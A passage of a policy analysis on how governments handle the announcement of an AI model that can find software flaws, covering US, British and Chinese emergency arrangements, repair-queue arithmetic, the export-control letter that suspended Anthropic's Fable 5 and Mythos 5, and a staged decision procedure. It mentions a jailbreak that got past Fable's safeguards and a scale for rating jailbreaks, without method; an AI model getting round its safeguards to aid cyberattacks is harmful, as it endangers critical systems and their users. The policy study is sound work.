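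Michael took on designing a system for developers to report breaches, jailbreaks and similar events. Two days after the meeting, Clayton suggested in a television interview that reporting might become mandatory. MeriTalk reported that he also rejected the idea that a developer could blame an autonomous model for a hack, saying, "If your product does that, you are responsible."

On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate investigations and prosecutions involving AI. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes it as the department's main point of contact with Clayton's group. A week later the Super Intelligence Force met again. According to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, Michael reported progress on national standards for incident reports, and members discussed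 how to persuade banks, energy companies and other critical businesses to report attacks that use AI.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus to respond rapidly when AI systems malfunction. The caucus will use members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out what happened. This could help Congress write better laws, but more people will also be calling the developer during the first day. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so any recommendation that needs a new law will go to a Congress that the president's party does not control.

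The task force has made it clearer who sets policy. Clayton's job includes developing "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*, and a good plan would fill the gap left in June. But a group that held formal meetings on 15 October and 12 November can't run a response hour by hour. Its recommendations should name a duty official who can start the plan at night, and make clear whether that official can overrule the Treasury.

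### Britain and China

In a British emergency, a lead department normally takes charge, and ministers and officials from other departments meet in the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms (COBR). For a cyberattack, the National Cyber Security Centre gives technical advice. This arrangement has a large advantage over the American one in June because everyone already knows where to meet and who normally chairs the meeting.

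It works less well when nobody has been attacked yet. A new model could concern the departments responsible for technology, security, banking and health all at once, and officials could spend the first afternoon deciding which of them leads. AISI's testing of the newest models, which ministers announced in October 2026, improved the advice these departments could expect, but AISI cannot order a hospital to install a software fix. Britain needs to settle in advance which department leads after an announcement, and when another takes over if an attack begins.

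China's general law for emergencies, the Emergency Response Law (revised in 2024), divides the work into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery. Officials grade natural disasters, accidents and public-health emergencies by severity. Local governments respond first, and a higher level of government takes over if an emergency is too large for them.

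The four phases are useful for checking any country's plan. The American arrangements of June concentrated on preparation and warning and hardly covered recovery, which is one reason Anthropic and the government had to negotiate the return of Fable 5 from the beginning. The Chinese approach also makes clear when responsibility should pass to a higher level.

Starting the response with local governments makes sense for a flood, which has a location, but less sense for a model that can break into common software and so threatens every province at once. Local officials may also have reasons to play down a problem before it reaches their superiors. For a model announcement, it would be better for the national government to start the response and pass tasks down.

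A small country could cheaply combine the best of these arrangements by keeping a permanent meeting room and chairperson, as Britain does, writing down when responsibility moves, as China does, and giving each agency a specific technical task, as the US did in June.

### What to tell the public before the claim is checked

Officials will have to make a public statement on the first evening, well before any test is complete. If they say nothing, people will have only the developer's account, but repeating the developer's claims would give those claims official backing that the evidence may not support.

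The American outages of November show how hard it is to reassure people, even with an explanation that may well be true. A large Microsoft outage and an emergency closure of US airspace came within days of failures at banks, websites and government agencies. Many Americans suspected a coordinated attack, possibly using AI. Clayton told a House committee that the failures were separate and linked to maintenance and technical changes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). No public evidence contradicted him, but lawmakers from both parties were sceptical. Republican Senator Rick Scott wrote that people felt they were not getting the whole story, and that as a member of Congress he felt the same.

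Some official statements about the disruptions were more useful than others. Trump's comment was "It's life". The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, said that two newly installed routers in Arkansas and Texas had triggered the airspace closure, and admitted that he did not know why they had malfunctioned. Other people could check that account. Markwayne Mullin, who was helping to lead the response, said he was 98% confident that foreign adversaries were not involved. Without the reasons behind that figure, a listener has to trust him completely or ignore it.

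A first statement can be short if it separates what the developer claims from what the government knows. For example:

> A company has announced an AI model that it says can find serious flaws in widely used software. Government specialists are testing this claim and have not yet confirmed it. We recommend installing security updates when your devices offer them. Hospitals, banks and public services are open as usual. We will publish more at 6 pm tomorrow, even if we have nothing new to report.

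The promised time gives journalists and worried businesses a reason to wait. Officials should check that the sentence about public services is true before they publish it, and remove it if it isn't. They should send operators of critical systems a separate message with a phone number and a list of products to check. They should keep those details out of the public statement, because a list of unrepaired products would also help attackers.

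Everyone who speaks for the government should then use the same text, so that their statements don't seem to conflict, as two American statements on encryption did in December.

### The first three days

#### Bringing in outside experts

By the second day, the lead official will need people who can read a model's test records, judge a software flaw and explain both to ministers. Few governments have many such people, and the US has been losing some of its own. Horizon reports that by June CISA had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that in November senators proposed more money and protections for CISA's staffing.

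Normal hiring is too slow to close the gap. A US federal agency typically takes around three months to fill a post, and a security clearance can take longer. A specialist who applied on the day of the announcement would probably start work after the early-access period ended.

The alternative is surge staffing, which means arranging in advance to borrow people for a few weeks. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, argued for it in a 2025 report on bringing technical experts into government during AI-related security crises. NSPM-11 takes a similar approach, directing the Office of Personnel Management to create an AI National Security Strategic Reserve, a pool of vetted outside experts whom the government can call on. The office also runs Tech Force, a programme that brings technologists into government for limited periods, and the June executive order expanded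 its cybersecurity hiring. Kupor leads the office and sits on the Super Intelligence Force, so the two should at least be able to coordinate.

Horizon runs a fellowship that places experts in government, so it has an interest in describing the shortage as urgent. But the staff losses at CISA are real, and a reserve is an inexpensive way to prepare for them. To be ready, each member needs a security clearance, a signed contract, and an employer who has agreed to release them at a day's notice, and these arrangements are easy to postpone. The lead official also has to know which companies each member cannot fairly assess, because many of the best-qualified people work for the developer that made the announcement or for one of its competitors.

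A government should list more specialists than it needs. If it needs 12 and expects one in three to be free in any given week, it should keep about 36 names. It should also phone them twice a year, because people change jobs and the number available could fall without anyone noticing.

Borrowed experts are most useful for technical judgments. They should not be responsible for any of the decisions in the plan, because they don't answer to ministers and will soon return to their employers.

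#### Getting companies to talk

The experts will need information that companies may be reluctant to give. A frank report describes what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards did not work. Hoefer points out that these facts help prevent the next incident but also help anyone who wants to sue or prosecute the company.

In October, leaders of the Super Intelligence Force warned developers that they would not tolerate late notification. In November, they asked agencies to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. That report describes the limit as a way to get AI companies to disclose serious incidents, but Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*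 describes relief for a different group, companies whose defences AI has overwhelmed.

Relief from liability is easier to defend for the victims of attacks. A company with reasonable protection in 2025 could find it inadequate a year later through no fault of its own. But relief for every victim would also cover companies that ignored a repair for months, and would remove one of their reasons to hurry. A narrower rule would prevent a company's report of an attack from being used against it if the company reported promptly, but would leave the company liable for repairs it neglected.

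CNA reported in November that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was due to expire in December. The law protects companies that monitor their networks for threats, since that monitoring might otherwise break surveillance rules, and it supports information sharing between businesses and government. Anyone writing a plan that relies on companies sharing what they find should check that the law still allows it.

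### Why a head start is not enough

A strong programming model helps attackers exploit flaws and defenders repair them. Which side benefits more depends largely on what happens after the model finds a flaw.

Defenders have some advantages. A software maker has the original code and knows how the product is supposed to work, while an attacker may have only the finished program. A defender with early access to the model can also search for flaws first. Once the maker repairs a flaw, no attacker can use it against anyone who has installed the repair.

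Attackers, however, need only one flaw that works. They don't have to write tidy code, keep old customers' systems running or wait for a quiet weekend to install anything. A defender has to go through several steps for each flaw:

1. Confirm that the flaw is real and not a mistake by the model.
2. Tell whoever maintains the software.
3. Write a repair and test that it doesn't break anything else.
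4. Release the repair to customers.
5. Install it on every affected machine.

A better model speeds up the search for security flaws and helps repair them. It helps much less with installing the repairs, which depends on thousands of separate organisations. Releasing a repair can even increase the danger for organisations that are slow to install it, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. A model that programs well can do this quickly.

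Early access therefore helps defenders only if they use the time to fix flaws. If they find flaws without fixing them, their systems remain just as vulnerable and more people know about the flaws.

### Getting flaws to the people who can fix them

#### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing was the first large attempt to use such a head start. Starting with large software makers made sense because one fix to a common operating system or browser protects millions of people.

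The project's main problem was that the model found flaws much faster than people could deal with them. In April, software makers had repaired fewer than 1% of the flaws, partly for this reason and partly because many had only just heard about them. A better measure of success would have been the number of dangerous flaws still on working systems when Fable 5 came out nine weeks later.

Glasswing also favours organisations that have engineers to spare. Much common software is open-source, which means anyone can read and reuse its code, and it is often maintained by volunteers who lack the time or money to secure it. In 2021, a single flaw in open-source software left hundreds of millions of devices open to attack (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). A company that sends a volunteer 50 reports from an AI model in one week adds a great deal of work while providing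 little help. Early-access programmes should therefore send a tested repair with each report whenever they can, and pay maintainers to review it.

#### The American clearinghouse

The US government launched its clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, on 14 July to bring reports of flaws together, so that companies do not waste effort searching for the same ones. A team of government and industry engineers then decides which flaws are most urgent and works on repairs, according to a White House official whom Gold quotes. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that the participants include developers of open-source AI models, though the White House did not name them.

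When the administration launched Gold Eagle, it had not announced which agency would run the initiative from day to day or how the information inside it would be protected, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Protecting that information is especially important because a central list of serious, unrepaired flaws would be among the most valuable things a foreign spy could steal.

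CISA and the Treasury later launched the software behind the clearinghouse. It receives reports of flaws, checks them and removes duplicates. Reports that meet the required standard then become cases in VINCE, the platform CISA already used to coordinate between the people who find flaws and the companies that fix them. CISA explained that AI now finds too many flaws for VINCE to handle alone, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*.

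This should speed up the first two steps of a repair. Duplicate reports are a serious problem when many companies run the same model on the same code, since each may describe the same mistake in slightly different words. Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but cannot order a company to make one. CISA can issue binding orders only to civilian federal agencies, so a private hospital or water company can ignore the warning.

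In August, Geller (2026) reported in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts said that the government had promised too much, but that the clearinghouse could help organisations decide what to repair first. That help would still be valuable, because most organisations cannot repair everything at once.

#### Faster installation in Britain

The British government has concentrated on repairing flaws after they are found. It reported that the time public bodies took to repair serious flaws in the domain name system, which directs users to the right website, had fallen from about 50 days to eight. A central service scans public bodies' systems, tells them what is wrong and follows up until the problem is fixed.

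The result probably does not apply to every kind of flaw. An engineer can often fix a domain-name problem by changing a setting, but a hospital may have to take a scanner out of use to update it. Even so, the example is encouraging because checking whether each organisation had made the repair, and contacting those that had not, required no advanced AI.

### A queue of 1,200 flaws

Simple arithmetic can show whether a month of early access is long enough. Suppose a model finds 1,200 serious flaws in the software that a country's public services use, and the makers can together fix 40 each working day. With *N* flaws, *r* repairs a day and *a* new flaws a day, the number of working days needed is

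T = N / (r − a)

If no new flaws arrive, T is 1,200 / 40, or 30 working days. That is 42 calendar days, 12 more than a 30-day early-access period. If the period began on a Monday, it would contain 22 working days, in which the makers would fix 880 flaws and leave 320.

The order in which the makers fix the flaws matters more than the total. Suppose 200 of the flaws would let an attacker take over a critical system from the internet. If the makers start with those, they finish them in five working days. If they fix flaws in the order they arrive, they will probably have fixed only about 33 of those 200 by then, and some of the rest will still be unfixed in the sixth week.

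A fix does not protect a system until its operators install it. The next table adds the two British repair times to the same queue, as if each were the delay between a fix's release and its installation. Each working week is counted as seven days.

| Time to install each fix | Worst 200 flaws installed by | All 1,200 installed by | Installed when early access ends on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **8 days** | Day 15 | Day 50 | About 600 |
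| **50 days** | Day 57 | Day 92 | None |

Even if software makers fix the most dangerous flaws first, systems stay exposed when operators are slow to install the fixes. The makers would finish fixing the worst 200 flaws in the first week, but the last of these would still be open to attack for nearly four weeks after early access ended. A government with money for only one improvement should therefore find out how long its own operators take to install fixes before it pays for more scanning.

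Teams working seven days a week could fix all 1,200 flaws in exactly 30 days, but installing the fixes would still take them past the deadline. Rushed repairs can also disrupt systems. Clayton told Congress that the November outages followed a large increase in upgrades, partly because AI tools were finding weaknesses faster than before. If he was right, efforts to protect people caused some of the disruption that frightened them. Operators should install urgent fixes on a few machines first, check that everything still works, and keep a way to return to the old version.

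New discoveries could delay the schedule more than any of this. If the model kept finding 30 serious flaws a day, the queue would shrink by only 10 a day, and clearing it would take 120 working days, or about five and a half months. If it found 40 a day, the queue would never shrink. The engineer in charge should therefore track the number of new flaws each day as well as the number of repairs. When flaws turn up faster than teams can fix them, operators need other protection, such as disconnecting old machines from the internet, limiting what each account can reach, and watching for intruders.

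### The deadline that nobody can extend

A developer can agree to extend early access by two weeks, but nobody can recall an open-weight model with similar abilities once it is released, and its users can remove its safeguards. The strongest open-weight models come mostly from Chinese developers, who have no obligation to delay their releases while another country repairs its systems.

AISI estimates that open-weight models lag by four to seven months, which gives officials a rough outer limit for repairs. In the illustrative queue, repairs finish on day 92 even with slow installation, within the four-month limit of about 120 days, but they miss it if the model keeps finding 30 new flaws a day. A month of early access is therefore too short to repair everything in this queue, but the time before open-weight models catch up is probably long enough if repairs begin at once and discoveries slow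 down.

Governments could have less time than estimated, because the gap has been narrowing. An attacker could also steal the original model, bypass its safeguards, or use a competitor's model with weaker safeguards. The gap starts when the leading model appears, so a government that takes a month to choose a lead official has used up a quarter of the shorter estimate before repairing anything.

These dates suggest two deadlines for fixing flaws. Operators should install fixes for the worst flaws before early access ends, even if this means postponing everything else. Within four months of the announcement, they should fix the rest and isolate or replace any machine they cannot repair, such as an old hospital scanner whose maker no longer exists.

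## Deciding whether to restrict the model

Repairs take weeks to reach every machine, and a restriction can keep a dangerous model away from most attackers in the meantime. This also gives officials a way to work out how long a restriction should last. Let *A* be the day the public would otherwise get the model, *R* the day operators finish installing fixes, and *E* the day attackers can get an equally able model elsewhere. The longest useful restriction, in days, is

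L = min(R, E) − A

In the illustrative queue of 1,200 flaws, early access ended on day 30, and operators who took eight days to install each fix finished on day 50. If open-weight models caught up around day 120, restricting the model for another 20 days after early access would give these operators enough time. Operators who took 50 days to install each fix would need 62 more days of restriction, until day 92. If other public models can already do the same thing, L is zero or negative, and a restriction gives operators no extra time.

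### Six options

The table runs from the mildest option to the strongest.

| Option | Legal basis | Speed | Who is affected | How it ends | How to challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No action** | None needed | Immediate | Nobody loses access, but everyone is exposed to misuse | New evidence changes officials' minds | Questions in the legislature |
| **Voluntary delay** | The developer's consent | Hours or days | Everyone waiting for the model | The developer decides | There is no order to appeal against |
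| **Negotiated staged release** | An agreement with the developer | Days or weeks | Anyone left off the list | A date or condition in the agreement | Usually only a complaint to the developer or the government |
| **Export-control letter** | The US Export Control Reform Act and its regulations | Hours | Foreign nationals in law; everyone in June 2026 | The Commerce Department withdraws it or grants a licence | A lawsuit, on narrow grounds |
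| **EU restriction** | The AI Act | Probably weeks or months | Users in the EU | The European Commission lifts it | A hearing, then the EU courts |
| **Emergency powers** | National or state emergency law | Hours | Whoever the order names | It expires, or officials or legislators end it | The courts and the legislature |

A voluntary delay is quick to arrange because it needs no legal power, but that also means nobody has to give reasons or set an end date. The delay may not be entirely voluntary. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that when OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request, it told officials which partners would have the model and called the limit a short-term step.

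Trump's executive order of 2 June bars mandatory licensing, preclearance and permits, but the bar limits only the order itself. Ten days later the Commerce Department used an older statute. The Center for American Progress argues that the voluntary process amounts to licensing in practice, while Senator Bernie Sanders, quoted by Lennett, complained that it does almost nothing to protect Americans. Both criticisms have some force, because a developer can legally refuse to take part but has good reason to fear the consequences of refusing.

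A negotiated staged release is usually better than an informal delay, provided the two sides write down who gets the model, who can add names to the list, and when the arrangement ends. The list should include foreign defenders from the start, or they will have to wait for access, as they did in June.

#### The European Union's powers

Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, including against American developers that offer their models in the EU. Developers must document what their models can do and reduce systemic risks, which include serious harm to public safety or security across the EU, according to Just Security.

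The Commission can demand documents and test a model itself. Under Article 93 of the Act, it can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer has a right to be heard and can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

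These powers have a clearer legal basis than anything the US government used in June, but they are designed for disputes that last months rather than hours. They also don't help if another government withdraws a model, because the Commission can remove an American model from the European market but cannot make the developer supply one.

### The American laws that might apply

No US law clearly allows the government to recall an AI model the way regulators can recall a drug, so lawyers have looked for powers in older statutes. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* lists the Defense Production Act, the export regulations, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), conditions on federal funding and the Federal Trade Commission's consumer-protection powers among the most promising options. It considers the Communications Act and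 the Atomic Energy Act less promising.

Title I of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the president put government orders ahead of other customers' orders, make companies accept contracts, and control how they distribute goods and services. Title VII lets the government demand information, and the Biden administration used it to make developers report on training and safety tests. After the Pentagon threatened to use Title I to obtain Claude on its own terms, Rozenshtein (2026) found in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the power to prioritise government orders is well established, but that the government has barely used the broader power to control distribution since the 1950s. Courts are also sceptical when an agency finds a vast new power in vague wording, an approach known as the major questions doctrine.

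Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to get things made, so it is poorly suited to shutting down a model. Its power to demand information could be much more useful in a crisis, because officials could use it to see a developer's test results. At the time of writing, Congress had last extended the Act to September 2026, so anyone planning to rely on it would need to check that it is still in force.

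IEEPA, the basis of many American sanctions, reaches further. The government has used it to stop companies from providing some cloud services to Russia. But the president must first declare a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, and it is hard to argue that Americans using an American product at home pose such a threat. The law also exempts "informational materials", which arguably include a model that produces text. *The Anthropic episode* (Christakis, 2026) concludes that export controls offered the government a more immediate route than any of the alternatives.

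### What the June letter claimed

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a notice to one company that it needs an export licence for a named item. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation would normally need. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never so broadly.

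Bloomberg published the letter four days after Anthropic received it. Lutnick relied on two powers. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets Commerce require a licence when an export might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about this. But the letter covered foreign nationals of every country, so a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia also applied to ordinary Canadians.

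#### Was using the model an export?

For the letter to work, Commerce had to show that the model was controlled technology, that a foreign user received it, and that this counted as an export even if the user was in the United States. The last point is well established, because American law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

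The second part is the weakest. Someone who uses Fable sends a prompt over the internet and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce said in 2016 that merely having potential access to a technology does not amount to its release. According to Mayer Brown, the department also treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on the department's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend those controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

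Commerce could reply that access to a model can transfer some of the technology, because a foreign company can ask the model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic has warned about this technique, called distillation. But people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, and the deemed-export rule still doesn't cover finished programs. Commerce could also argue that some of the model's answers, such as code for a cyberattack, could themselves be controlled technology. That might justify blocking those answers, but Lutnick's letter covered the whole model and did not specify any answers.

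Lawyers disagreed about how strong the government's position was. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, written before the letter became public, Rozenshtein (2026) called the legal basis plausible and the facts murky. Harvard Law Review, which had the text, found the basis "novel and uncertain". According to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*, Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict ordinary access at all. On balance, Commerce could probably have controlled the model's weights, but probably not a customer's conversation with the model.

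No company could safely test that view by ignoring the letter, because the government had threatened criminal penalties in it. Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers. Its grounds were narrow because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from most ordinary court review. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which removed most of what the company wanted a court to undo.

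#### How a partial ban became a worldwide shutdown

Christakis argues that the letter singled out foreign nationals because export law works that way. In the 1990s, for example, the US restricted exports of strong encryption but let Americans use it freely. Officials had first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models from everyone, so they apparently never aimed to reserve them for Americans.

Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, and a better login page would not have solved this because many people reach a model through other companies' products. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that a sales platform or programming tool can automatically pass a foreign employee's request to a model. Anthropic might see only the American company that owned the account. The order took effect immediately and carried criminal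 penalties, so switching off both models was the only safe way to comply.

The letter also covered Anthropic's foreign staff, except U.S. permanent residents. The legal case was stronger for employees who work directly with the weights. But Rozenshtein points out that these might be the researchers the company needed to fix the problem. Two weeks later Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5.

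#### What changed in November

In November Commerce made the strongest version of its argument harder to use. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November formally rescinds a Biden-era regulation that had put the weights of some advanced models on the list of controlled items. The Trump administration had already said it would not enforce that regulation.

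The same rule covers remote access to computing power, but not to models. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre they know provides large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Commerce can again extend the requirement by informing a particular company. This approach is legally firmer because a chip is plainly something a company exports. But it gives officials no clearer power over a newly announced model, so the next letter restricting a model would face the same objections as the last.

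### What the shutdown meant for allies

European politicians from the far right to the far left reacted angrily. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a nation dependent on others for technology can be "unplugged overnight". Christakis disagrees with those who thought the restriction targeted Europe, since Americans lost the models too. He is probably right about the motive, but a French hospital using a model to find software flaws would have lost it anyway.

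The US government was asking allies to accept a risk that it would not accept for itself. A week before the letter, Trump had told security agencies in NSPM-11 to make sure that no company could disable an AI system that American forces depend on. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that the government then made Anthropic do much the same to allied governments, some of which were using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems.

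Some Europeans concluded they were better off without such models. Christakis considers this a reasonable long-term goal but bad advice for anyone who has to defend a network now. Allied governments would do better to seek a written promise of notice before a shutdown and an exemption for named defenders. They should also keep a second model from another developer ready for repair work, preferably an open-weight one that nobody can switch off, even if it is less capable.

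### Five tests of the letter

To restrict a model fairly, a government should state its evidence, go no further than the danger requires, give those affected some notice, allow an independent review, and say how the restriction will end. The June letter did badly on most of these points.

Lutnick gave no details of the threat, and the evidence behind the letter looked weaker as time passed. According to Christakis, the New York Times reported that the NSA took no part in the decision itself, and that some of the officials involved later considered the document that alarmed them misleading. Anthropic found that models including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer, could reproduce the attack code in Amazon's report. If that is right, attackers already had the ability and L was below zero. Those are Anthropic's own tests, but government testers could have run the same prompts on other models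 before anyone sent a letter.

The measure was also much broader than the problem. Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards, but the government also restricted Mythos 5, which only a few vetted defenders had. Officials had other worries about who was using Anthropic's cyber models, such as the South Korean company they suspected of links to China, but those worries would have justified removing only the users in question.

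Anthropic got an afternoon's notice, and allies got none. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the public-notice and consultation process that the law requires before a technology is identified for control. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), contains 12 questions, several of which would make a good checklist for any future order. These include whether other models have the same ability, who decides when to restore access, and what the developer must do first.

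Nobody outside the administration had to approve or review the decision. The letter set no end date for the controls and no condition for lifting them, and Anthropic had to negotiate both. When Lutnick lifted the controls after 18 days, he said the department had evaluated the risks "now presented" by the models. That wording suggests that Anthropic's changes mattered, but Lutnick did not set a general standard for the next developer. AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (2026) accuses Commerce of having "strong-armed" the company.

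The letter therefore failed the first four tests and came closest to passing the fifth. Officials may still have acted in good faith. David Sacks said the jailbreak could make Fable work as a cyber weapon, and a government that believed this had strong reason to act that weekend.

### When a restriction is worth its cost

The best argument for restricting a model is that some harm cannot be undone. A developer can restore access after a mistaken shutdown, but nobody can recall stolen medical records or an open-weight model. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) add in *The Next Mythos Moments* that cyber threats are among the easier to manage, because defenders may need only a few weeks to repair important software. Vaccines and protective equipment take far longer to prepare, so a model that helped people make biological weapons would justify a longer delay.

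But a restriction also keeps defenders from using the model. Security professionals who objected to the June order wrote that it had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House’s export controls on Anthropic*. This harm is greatest after release, when repair teams have come to depend on the model. A staged release avoids most of it, so officials should try to decide before the public gets the model.

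A power to restrict models is also easy to abuse. The administration was in court with Anthropic at the time, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. Because Commerce had published no standard that applied to every developer, outsiders could not be sure that the dispute played no part in the decision. Leicht and Phillips-Robins also warn that if reporting a danger might lead to a shutdown, executives may hesitate to tell the government about the next danger, and officials would lose some of their best early warnings.

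Restrictions can also help rivals in other countries. Foreign customers who lose an American model without warning have a reason to buy a Chinese or European one. The security benefit also disappears once an equally able open-weight model is available, which AISI estimates will happen within months. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that governments and companies already spend too much effort on limiting access and too little on making systems harder to attack.

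These objections count most heavily against long restrictions and those without a repair programme, since a delay helps only while operators are installing fixes.

### Putting limits into law

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the statutory process the company called for in June should be transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. Two days before the letter, Amodei had proposed mandatory tests by qualified outsiders for cyber and biological threats, loss of control, and automated AI research. He also wanted protection against political favouritism. Anthropic would gain from predictable rules, particularly if they also applied to its competitors, but that is not a reason to reject them. Any American licensing law would have to survive a challenge under the First Amendment, which may protect some of what models produce.

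Until such a law exists, governments may reach for general emergency powers. Many American states wrote theirs with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind, and some let a governor suspend regulations or seize property after almost any man-made disaster. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, proposes agreeing on limits before an AI emergency:

- An independent technical body must find that a specific kind of harm has occurred or is likely. A developer's internal warning or public anxiety would not be enough.
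- The declaration must lapse unless the legislature approves it within a short period, such as 14 days.
- Each renewal needs a new vote and new evidence, and the law must list which powers officials may use for AI.

States learned the value of limiting emergency powers during the Covid-19 pandemic. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely. In 2021, Pennsylvania's voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extended them, and legislators in Kentucky and Ohio also imposed limits. These changes came after governors had used the powers, when people's views of the limits often depended on their views of the governor.

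Cato wrote its proposals for state governors, but they would suit a national government too. Under a 14-day rule, the controls in the June letter would have ended on 26 June, four days early, unless Congress had approved them by then. The requirement for an independent finding is harder to meet in the first hours, when testers may have barely started. A very short pause could cover that period, as long as it ended automatically.

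### A decision procedure

Before choosing a step, officials should ask four questions in this order:

1. Can other available models already do the same thing?
2. Can the developer fix the problem, or switch off only the dangerous function?
3. Which defenders would lose the model, and can they keep it?
4. Which law allows the restriction, and for how long?

If the problem is a jailbreak, officials also need to judge how serious it is. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that rates how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. Anthropic says the June jailbreak would score high for ease but low for added ability, since older models could do the same. Governments could adopt the scale, but should not let a developer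 score its own model.

The periods below are illustrative. Each step would need a law or agreement that allows it, and it is doubtful that the United States has one for the compulsory steps.

| Step | Evidence that justifies it | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|
| **No restriction** | Nobody outside the developer has confirmed the danger, or other available models can do the same | Officials look again after each new test |
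| **Voluntary delay** | A credible tester finds that an unreleased model can complete a simulated attack without help | After 14 days, unless the developer agrees to more |
| **Staged release** | Government testers confirm the finding, and urgent flaws remain unrepaired | When operators have installed the urgent fixes, or after 30 days if nobody renews it |
| **Short compulsory pause** | A credible warning of harm that would be hard to reverse, which testers have not had time to check | After 72 hours, with no renewal on the same evidence |
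| **Order against one function or group of users** | Testers reproduce the problem, no other available model offers the same ability, and the developer has not fixed it | After 14 days, or earlier if testers confirm a fix |
| **Full suspension** | As above, the problem helps with many kinds of attack, and the developer cannot carry out a narrower order | After 14 days, unless an independent reviewer approves one extension |
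| **Emergency powers** | An independent technical body finds that serious harm is happening or imminent, and no ordinary law can stop it | After 14 days, unless the legislature approves an extension |

Every compulsory order should name its reviewer and exempt the staff needed to repair the model, whatever their nationality. It should also exempt vetted defenders, including those in allied countries, unless they contribute to the problem. The reviewer and the developer's cleared staff should see any secret evidence.

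Under this procedure, officials in June could have shown Amazon's report to Anthropic on the Friday and ordered a 72-hour pause of Fable, while letting vetted users keep Mythos 5. Government testers would have had the weekend to try the same prompts on older models. If they had got the results Anthropic later published, Fable would have been back by Monday evening, and the company could have trained its new filter while people used the model.

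## Planning for faster AI research and for lost programming work

A new model's effects on AI research and programmers' jobs would take months to appear, so an emergency meeting on the evening of the announcement would achieve little. Officials need regularly collected statistics, a threshold for each one, and a policy ready to start when the statistic crosses its threshold.

### How much faster could research get?

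AI researchers spend only part of their time programming. They also choose ideas, wait for experiments to finish and argue about what the results mean. If a model speeds up only the programming, the rest of the work limits the total gain. Let *f* be the share of research time spent programming, and *s* the number of times faster the programming gets:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If researchers spend 40% of their time programming and a new model makes programming ten times as fast, research as a whole goes about 1.56 times as fast (1 / (0.6 + 0.04)). If programming took no time at all, research would go about 1.67 times as fast, which is less than 7% faster than with the new model.

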